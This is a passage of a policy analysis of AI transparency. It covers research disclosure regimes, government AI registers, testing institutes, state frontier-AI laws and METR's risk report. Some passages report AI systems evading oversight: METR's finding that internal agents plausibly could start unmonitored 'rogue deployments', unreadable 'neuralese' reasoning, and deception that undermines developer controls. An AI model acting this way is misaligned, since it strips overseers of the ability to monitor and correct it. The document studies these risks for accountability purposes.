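Under filtered transparency, the researchers work at a secure site with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors report on what happens there, and the public may see versions of the reports that both governments have approved. This comes close to total research transparency if there are few redactions, but the public learns little if there are many. The researchers can go home, however, so they can carry information out of the site in their memory.

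Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors have to stay on site and can't send any information out. Only model weights leave, and they go to the facilities that serve customers. People outside can use the finished models but have to trust the auditors about everything else.

The fourth regime is a halt to large-scale AI research, which governments enforce through declarations of computing power and physical inspections. It is part of a different plan from the one the AI Futures Project recommends, and it leaves much less to disclose.

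| Regime | Who sees new research | How well the public can discuss safety cases | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, almost immediately | Very well | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, with reports for the public | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | Not at all | About 14% |
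| Halting large-scale research | Nobody, because there is none | No new safety cases to discuss | No estimate |

The percentages are the AI Futures Project's guesses at how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders such as covert projects. The figure for total research transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of improvements to large datasets, which are harder to pass on than ideas. The project calls the guesses very rough, notes that they were not made by security experts, and invites such experts to make their own. It would also like forecasts of how fast algorithms would leak. Speed could matter as much as the share, since a method that leaks after two years helps a rival much less than one that leaks after two weeks.

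If the guesses are right, moving from total to filtered transparency prevents only about 30% of the leaks, while moving to algorithmic security prevents about 79%. Filtered transparency with heavy redactions looks like a poor compromise in that case, because the public loses most of its view of the research and rivals still get nearly half of the algorithms. But if only 20% leaked under filtered transparency, it would provide much of the third regime's security without confining anyone. The ranking of the regimes therefore depends on the leak rate under filtered transparency, which nobody knows well.

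### Covert projects, misuse and lost property

Published algorithms would help anyone who wanted to develop AI in secret. The United States and China might both keep to the agreed limits at their known facilities while one of them ran a hidden project using the latest published methods. Someone might also discover an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build a dangerous system with too little hardware for inspectors to detect. A government that starts with secrecy can publish later, but it can't undo publication. That is a strong argument for caution when the risks are so uncertain.

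The AI Futures Project's main answer is to limit the discovery of dangerous algorithms. Its plan tries to get most progress from more computing power or from improvements that are hard to copy. A verifiable agreement requires that American and Chinese officials can both inspect the research, so keeping it from the public wouldn't keep it from the two governments most able to run a hidden project. Secrecy could still keep the research from smaller groups. The AI Futures Project's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

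Keeping weights secret doesn't fully prevent misuse either. Some capable models already have public weights, and a newly published technique might make them much more dangerous. A company that sells access to a model can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a copy on someone else's computer. Published improvements could add more danger as these open models become more capable.

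Total research transparency would also reveal developers' algorithms, which the AI Futures Project describes as their main advantage over competitors. The project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it. But the project counts the loss of this advantage partly as a benefit, because companies would have less reason to race.

Its example is "neuralese", a form of reasoning inside a model that people can't read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company has an incentive to investigate neuralese in case a competitor does so first. Requiring companies to publish every discovery immediately would weaken that incentive, because competitors would share any advantage a company gained by giving up readable reasoning. Some incentive would probably remain, since the first company to use a discovery might still profit before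 the others caught up. The requirement would also weaken the incentive to find useful algorithms, not just dangerous ones.

Charnock and colleagues also see an incentive to avoid embarrassing research under milder forms of disclosure. The problem may be greater there than under total research transparency, where outsiders could buy computing time and run the missing tests themselves. If only the developer can test a model, a rule requiring it to publish bad results needs to be combined with a rule about which tests it must run.

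### Openness and the race

Whether openness makes AI development safer depends partly on what developers are open about. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in ai development*, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. The long-term effects are more complex, and whether they are good may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to give equal weight to all future ones. People alive today could gain a lot from getting useful AI sooner, but if all future generations count equally, a delay of a few years matters little compared with the risk of a disaster.

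Bostrom considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good on both views. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could be harmful because it could narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four months for a safety test. It can run the test and stay ahead. But if publishing its methods cuts its lead to one month, running the test would put it behind. A developer determined to win would then skip any safety measure that delayed it by more than a month.

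By this reasoning, the model specs and safety cases that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to publish are among the safer disclosures. They also wanted developers to announce new capabilities, which is less clearly safe. Such an announcement reveals no method, but rivals may work faster once they know that something is possible. Leaving out the developer's name helps only a little, since rivals would still know that one of a handful of companies had succeeded.

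Secrecy also has strategic dangers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers it justified to fear that the power to create artificial general intelligence and decide its values could end up in a few hands. Total research transparency would help other companies and countries catch up. It would also make it much harder for a company or government to train a model to be secretly loyal to it, because people could examine the training records.

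Bostrom's concern about a close race can be reconciled with the case for total research transparency. In the AI Futures Project's plan, governments limit the pace of development and every company has to publish, so a company that stops to run a test doesn't lose its place to one that continues. Without such limits, publication could produce the close race that Bostrom describes. The case for total research transparency is therefore much stronger as part of an international agreement than as advice to a single company today.

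### Desirable but unlikely

Cotra finds total research transparency attractive because she has seen how much less an outside evaluator can learn without it. For METR's cross-company risk report, she and her colleagues had to explain in advance how each piece of information they wanted to publish bore on misalignment. They could ask whether companies used neuralese, and all four said they did not, but they could not ask companies to describe their training process in detail or ask other open questions that might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

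Companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when a wider circle of peers saw it, they raised many new points. With total research transparency, those peers could have raised them from the first day. Cotra also expects transparency to make rules easier to enforce, because outsiders could see whether a company was following them. The rules could then be less detailed, since rival companies' researchers would notice if a company followed the letter of a rule but violated its purpose.

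She still thinks such a regime is unlikely. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to sacrifice much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and hopes it will include more embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a developer. Although METR does this kind of work, she argues that anything less than total research transparency makes it harder to know whether an AI system deserves trust. Her account of METR's difficulties is more credible because she seems to be arguing against her own interest.

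The AI Futures Project accepts that its preferred regime would leak the most algorithms, but recommends it because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects. This judgement depends on how much regulation would improve under public scrutiny. If scrutiny prevented a serious mistake about which systems are safe, it could be worth a large increase in leaks. If officials ignored most of the criticism, the leaks would help rivals with little benefit to the public.

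A developer can disclose more than it does now without settling this question. It can publish the share of training changes that a person reviews, or the conditions for ending a pause, without revealing an algorithm. Covert projects are a reason to keep some research secret, but not a good reason to withhold facts like these.

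## What governments would disclose

Governments also have information about frontier AI that the public lacks. They can disclose or withhold their own uses of AI, what they learn from testing companies' models, their agreements with companies and other states, and their reasons for acting or not acting. Openness about one of these is weak evidence of openness about the others. For example, a government could list every chatbot on its websites and still hide the test results that led it to block a model.

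### Registers of government AI

A government's own use of AI is the easiest of the four to study, because many governments publish lists of the tools they use. GPAI's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* describes a 2024 analysis of 69 such lists from around the world.

Britain uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments to publish a record if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect members of the public, or if it deals with the public directly. The requirement covers a program that scores people's eligibility for benefits, but not one that schedules internal meetings or forecasts demand for a public service. It starts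 when a tool reaches the pilot stage, so departments don't have to disclose tools still in development.

The exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials consider what they would release if someone requested the complete record. If they would release everything, they publish it all. If they would black out some details, they remove those details or describe them more generally. In the rare case where they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. Only this last outcome creates a deep secret, because in the other cases readers know the tool exists and can ask what is missing.

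*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that Britain had 125 records by April 2026, up from nine at an earlier count in Global Government Forum's *AI in the public sector*. Departments had met a pledge to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. But the pledge left out the public bodies attached to the departments, and each organisation identifies its own tools, so meeting it does not show that the list is complete. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, which summarises a discussion among researchers, lawyers and journalists, reports that some relevant systems are missing. Police forces don't have to take part, and had submitted two records when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered a request about them. The scheme excludes the intelligence agencies because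 the Freedom of Information Act does not cover them.

The American inventory covers more kinds of use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies must report AI in development, in trials, in operation or recently retired, and should include a use if they are unsure whether it qualifies. They can report twenty common uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, as general categories. For "high-impact" uses in operation, they must also report on testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

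The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit AI inventories. Other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. They can also withhold a use from the public version if the law protects the information, but they can't do so to hide inefficiency, violations of the law or embarrassing facts.

Other governments should copy an American rule on waivers of AI safety requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The public can then see how often officials make exceptions, even when what the tools do stays secret.

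### How complete the registers are

US agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69% increase from 2024, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a 105% increase, from 1,757 to 3,611. Their 2025 totals agree, so their 2024 figures must differ. A 69% increase implies about 2,140 uses in 2024, and the lower figure of 1,757 may be an early count that missed late submissions.

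Neither percentage is a good measure of how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its actual use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the increase Brookings found. A government that discloses more of its AI use can therefore appear to be using much more AI than before.

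The entries for riskier uses have the largest gaps. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies have since added to their entries. The Labor Department, for example, told FedScoop that it now met all the requirements.

Agencies also decide which AI uses count as high-impact. The Biden administration required extra information if AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, while the Trump administration requires it only if AI is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that lost the higher-risk label, including nine for law enforcement. One kind of tool that lost the label helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. Such a tool can delay an investigation even if an agent makes every final decision, so the older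 test seems better.

Auditors can find omissions in an AI inventory that its readers can't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the tax agency's inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, so the public could learn of fewer than half. GAO also found that officials had left several AI tools for building criminal cases out of the inventory altogether.

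Important uses of AI are likely to stay out of both countries' registers if they are military or look too ordinary to report. The United States exempts military uses. Brookings mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Claude in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, a use that the inventory would not have disclosed. Both countries treat transcribing meetings as a minor office task, but mySociety points out that a social worker's AI transcript can influence later decisions about a child. British councils, which employ many social workers, don't have to publish records at all.

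### Test results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test companies' models. AISI is part of a government department, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

AISI publishes much of its work as general research. For example, it compared the hacking abilities of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An official can use this result to estimate how long a hospital has to improve its security after a closed model acquires a new hacking ability. AISI has sometimes withheld models' names. In a May 2024 update, it used colours as code names, so readers could learn what current models could do but not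 which company's model to avoid.

CAISI's best-known evaluations concern Chinese models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones and reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American ones. This helps companies choose a model, but CAISI is also supposed to promote American industry, so it has an incentive to publicise a foreign competitor's faults. It has less incentive to publicise the faults of American developers, who let it test their models voluntarily. Publishing results about American models is feasible, since the British and American institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

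Both institutes could address suspicions of selective publication by listing every model they test, with the dates, the kind of access they had and whether they published the results. If CAISI had tested ten models and published only the three worst foreign results, readers of the list would notice. The list would reveal nothing about how to misuse a model. Developers might object that it would reveal unreleased models, but the institutes could add those entries after release.

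Governments should also list the models they were unable to test. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. AISI had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, its director explained that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). Without such an explanation, the public might take AISI's silence about a model to mean it had found nothing wrong.

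### Agreements and reasons

The request to withhold models from AISI is another reason for governments to publish their arrangements with companies. A senior US official told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both can be true if American officials tested Astra first. But outsiders can't tell whether the government applied its policy consistently, because they know of it only from unnamed officials. A one-page public rule stating who tests first, and for how long, would let outsiders check this without revealing anything about the models.

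Agreements between states are harder to interpret because each government describes them to its own public. Axios reported that after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the name. Reuters reported that China said it valued the American use of the term, but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

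The accounts' different terms, "superintelligence" and "AI", may be only a matter of diplomatic style. They could also reflect a disagreement about what the talks cover, since talks on superintelligence would concentrate on the most advanced systems, while talks on AI could include almost anything. The claims that appear in both accounts are the most credible, because neither government had to repeat the other's version. The governments could publish one agreed text listing the topics, the participants and any obligations, and confirm after each meeting that it had taken place. Neither step would reveal what their diplomats said.

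A government's reasons matter most when it intervenes or decides not to. For example, when the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public needed to know which risk justified it, what evidence officials had and what would make them reverse it. Governments can more easily avoid giving reasons for inaction, since there may be no announcement to explain. British parliamentary committees can partly remedy this. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government could reject these proposals but was expected to respond within two months.

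### The case for secrecy

The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for technical details. If a test shows that a model can help someone attack a power grid, publishing the full report might help an attacker too. The ATRS policy gives the example of a defence tool whose datasets could show an enemy how to evade it. These risks are a reason to withhold the datasets and the method of attack, but a much weaker reason to hide that officials ran a test or changed a policy because of it.

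Officials also need candid advice, which publicity can discourage, although the Federal Reserve transcripts suggest that publicity also leads to better preparation, which may outweigh this harm. Those transcripts are published after five years, but publication can be faster. The Prime Minister's Office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Andy Burnham one day after it was dated. However, the institute may have written the letter for publication and given franker advice elsewhere.

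Secrecy can also help negotiators. A government that reveals the weakest terms it would accept will probably get those terms. Public statements also make compromise harder. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that negotiators whose own side is watching may take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later said that they would never have adopted a constitution if the debates had been public. This argument supports secrecy for the talks more than for their result, and the delegates did publish the Constitution before the states voted on it.

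Critics of secrecy reply with three main proposals, all of which allow some secrets. Governments can publish their rules on what can be kept secret, who may authorise secrecy and for how long. They can give legislators and independent inspectors access to what the public can't see. And they can release secret records after a fixed time.

Published rules help only if someone can enforce them. OMB's ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment closely follows a rule in Executive Order 13526, which has governed American classification since 2009. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an official has broken such a rule because the evidence is in the secret document, so enforcement depends on inspectors who can read it.

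Inspectors depend on agencies to answer honestly and give them access to records. In 2014, the US Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of records and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA disputed parts of the report, but the case suggests that legislators need the original records as well as briefings. It also shows that a committee can discover a serious problem years too late to prevent it.

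### A classified frontier AI project

Suppose a government secretly trains a frontier model to find weaknesses in other countries' software. After a year, its staff also use the model to write training code for a successor, and ministers must decide whether to let the current model operate on military networks. It could harm many people who don't know it exists.

Neither register would list the project. The American inventory would exclude it as a national security system, and the British one would exclude it if an intelligence agency ran it. A British military project would be exempt if officials refused to confirm its existence.

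The three replies could still make the project more accountable:

| Measure | What it could provide | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The public knows who can approve training and use, which tests are compulsory and how many requirements officials have waived | Officials break the rules unseen |
| Access for legislators and inspectors | People outside the project can object before ministers decide | They hear one prepared briefing or lack the expertise to question it |
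| Release after a fixed time | Historians and voters can judge the decisions, and officials know that they will | The records come too late to change anything |

Legislators would need their own technical staff to avoid depending on a single briefing. At least some inspectors should be able to work at the site, examine incident records and run tests on the model. The inspectors could publish a yearly statement on whether the project followed its rules, how many serious incidents it had and whether anyone denied them access.

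The usual delays in releasing government records are far too long for AI. British departments normally transfer records to the National Archives after 20 years, and American classified records become due for automatic declassification after 25. Several generations of models could be released and replaced before the public saw any of the evidence. A government could instead publish an AI project's rules immediately, a general account of incidents and safety arguments after a year, and technical details only when they were no longer dangerous. The US government did something similar six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, when it released the Smyth Report, which explained the science and organisation of the atomic bomb project but left out much of the engineering. Although the report came out quickly, the public still learned of the bomb only after it had been used.

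These measures work much less well if the government won't admit that the project exists. It could still publish general rules for all secret AI projects, but voters could not object to a particular one. Secrecy has some value, because revealing the project to a rival might speed up a race. But a large computing centre is hard to hide, and foreign intelligence services may find it before the country's own citizens do. In that case, secrecy would mainly hide the project from the people it is supposed to protect. A government that wants to conceal a project's existence, and not just its methods, should therefore have to persuade the legislature and renew the case every few months.

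### What openness ratings measure

The Global Right to Information Rating, run by the Centre for Law and Democracy, is one of the best-known measures of government openness. It scores a country's access-to-information law out of 150 on 61 indicators, including who can make a request, which bodies must answer, how broad the exceptions are and whether applicants can appeal. These criteria are also useful for judging secrecy about AI, because a law with narrow exceptions and an independent appeals body makes it harder for officials to conceal an embarrassing test result.

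But the rating assesses the law, not how officials apply it. Afghanistan's law ranked first in the years before the Taliban seized power in 2021, but its score did not show whether Afghans could obtain information from the new government. The rating would also stay the same if a government with a good law started a classified AI project or stopped publishing its tests. The World Justice Project measures practice more directly by asking the public and legal experts about their experience of open government, but its questions are too general to show whether officials disclose much about frontier AI.

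Government practice can fall well behind the law even without a change of regime, as it has in Australia. The country's Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish details of their decision-making powers and the rules they use to make decisions, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. All 23 published the general information that the Act requires, but only four disclosed that they used automated decision-making, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

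Some of the other agencies may not have used their authority to automate, so they shouldn't all be accused of concealment. But at least one did automate. It stated that it didn't use AI without human oversight, while a program on its website calculated people's fees. The statement could be literally true, because a simple calculator isn't AI, but it would probably have misled readers. Australia also requires agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, and the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little information.

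Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, follow David Heald in calling transparency nominal if people can't understand or use the information. Rating a government's laws or counting its register entries can't show whether its transparency is more than nominal. A better test of a register would be for researchers to find tools independently, for instance in contracts and court cases, and check how many are registered. If they found 40 tools that the government should have registered and only 30 were there, the register would be missing a quarter of that sample. It might be missing a larger share of the tools outside the sample, since a tool that never appears in a contract or court case is harder for anyone to find.

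## How disclosed claims are checked

A developer's claim that it is careful is weak evidence if a careless developer would say the same. Suppose half of all developers monitor their internal models adequately and say so, and 90% of the others also say they do. The chance that a developer's claim is true is then about 53%, barely above the 50% chance before it made the claim. Suppose an outside evaluator then examines the monitoring, and would approve 95% of adequate systems but only 20% of inadequate ones. If the evaluator approves, the chance that the claim is true rises to about 84%.

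An unchecked claim deserves more credit if it is unwelcome to the company making it, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. For most other claims, the value of verification depends on what outsiders can access. Anyone with an account can repeat a public test on a released model, but the public cannot see how a company's staff monitor an internal one. To check claims about a company's internal practices, the public relies on laws against false statements, investigators the company lets in, and employees who report what they know.

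### What California's SB 53 makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

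A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, security for unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can meet this requirement by including the summaries in a system card.

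The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

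The public learns much less about internal models. The act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a model like Model 2, which only staff use, triggers no public report. The developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

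Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must report annually to the legislature and the governor, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Lawmakers justified keeping the incident reports confidential by saying that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

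Many worrying events would not count as critical safety incidents. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts if the model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during an evaluation, so a developer might argue it had no duty to report such an event.

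SB 53 checks published claims mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what developers say about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and what large developers say about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies to unpublished statements too, so a false answer to an evaluator's questionnaire might break the law. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

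SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks may matter more than any of the listed disclosures. If a developer's framework promises regular risk reports on internal models, the state can fine the developer for not producing them, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require such reports. The developer can still remove the promise, but it must publish the change and a justification.

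The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the earlier bill, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue. A large developer is therefore more likely to obey out of fear of bad publicity or a series of violations than out of fear of a single fine.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

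New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the main text of New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those who don't sign the code must still obey the act.

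| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Public receives | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
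| Only authorities receive | Incident reports, and summaries of internal-use assessments | Same as California | Same as California | Incident reports, and fuller frameworks and model reports |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
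| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A small difference in wording may make New York's frameworks more informative than California's. California requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. A company could more easily satisfy California's requirement with a statement of principles. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act. That office could specify how much detail is enough.

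The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois help officials but do little for the public. A New York developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. But the state's first public summary is not due until 2028, and Illinois' is not due until 2029. Officials could therefore learn of an early 2027 incident in Illinois within three days, while the public might wait two years for a state report that omits the developer's name.

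Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's framework requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may know no more about the audit than the public does.

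These audits will show whether a developer keeps its promises, but not necessarily whether its models are safe. Suppose one company promises that a human expert will review every change to its training code, and 97% of changes are reviewed. Its auditor should report a deviation. A rival that promises only "appropriate" review may get a clean audit while reviewing 20% of changes. Readers who compare the two results without comparing the frameworks would trust the rival more, even though it reviews a much smaller share of its changes.

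The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Their support is some evidence that they could accept its requirements, though they may also want competitors to face the same duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar and developers generally use one model across the country. The laws also share most of their gaps, especially the confidentiality of assessments of internal use.

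The EU Code gives authorities more information than it gives the public. Signatories send the EU's AI Office reports explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, but they publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also expects independent outsiders to evaluate the models themselves, whereas the checks in Illinois cover compliance. European officials may therefore be able to check a safety claim quite thoroughly, while the public sees little more than the public in California does.

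### Trusting first and verifying later

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because AI changes quickly, lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm. SB 53 is a compromise. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify what the companies say, and what they learn informs later laws.

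SB 53 does much more to make companies disclose information than to verify it. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act doesn't give it the power to inspect a company or test a model. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect a violation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

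They also describe choices officials must make in applying the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. The first choice is difficult because the 10²⁶ threshold may no longer identify the most advanced models as training methods change. A company that learned to make an equally dangerous model with half the computing power would not be covered. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much computing power a company has used. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

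Sorting incident reports poses a similar problem. Officials who accept only reports of actual harm will overlook near misses that could warn them of worse, but if they encourage reports of every odd output, they may not get to an important one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent as models improve, so an office that can handle a few reports in 2026 may be unable to handle hundreds later. They also warn that the law will need to respond if AI fully automates AI research, which could make quarterly reports far too slow.

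The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law, so readers have reason to check whether the report is too favourable to the companies or the state. However, its list of unsolved problems suggests that its writers were not trying to please either.

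### Federal law

Congress could override the state laws, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

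Federal pre-emption could improve or reduce transparency. California, New York and Illinois already let federal rules replace some of their own if they are at least equivalent. California and New York allow this for incident reports, though New York still requires copies. Illinois also allows it for risk mitigation and audits, but the federal system must include independent audits. Congress does not have to respect any of these conditions. It could make disclosure duties uniform and extend them to internal models, or replace fifty possible state laws with one that requires less than SB 53.

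A federal bill like the one Anthropic proposed in October 2026 should therefore give the public at least as much information as the state laws do, including frameworks, changes to them and Illinois' audits. It should also let states add requirements, so that one state can find out whether a new kind of disclosure works before others adopt it, as Illinois may do with audits.

### How METR made its risk report

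Outside investigators can examine claims that laws leave vague. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the risk of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026).

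METR tested the companies' internal models and could read their chains of thought. It also wrote a detailed questionnaire about the models' capabilities, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them. Each company's official answers included non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

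METR didn't need the companies' approval for its public report, so they couldn't suppress its conclusions, but they did control much of the evidence. METR could say that a company's monitoring was weak, for example, even if the company prevented it from showing why. This makes the conclusions harder to check. Readers also couldn't see where all the gaps were, because METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. METR's general statement that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing helps, but readers have to trust its judgement of what was important.

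METR couldn't ask the companies open questions about training, so the questionnaire was better suited to comparing companies on known risks than to discovering unknown ones.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Other evaluators should do the same, since it takes little effort and lets readers separate the conclusions they can check from those they must take on trust.

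### Evidence transparency

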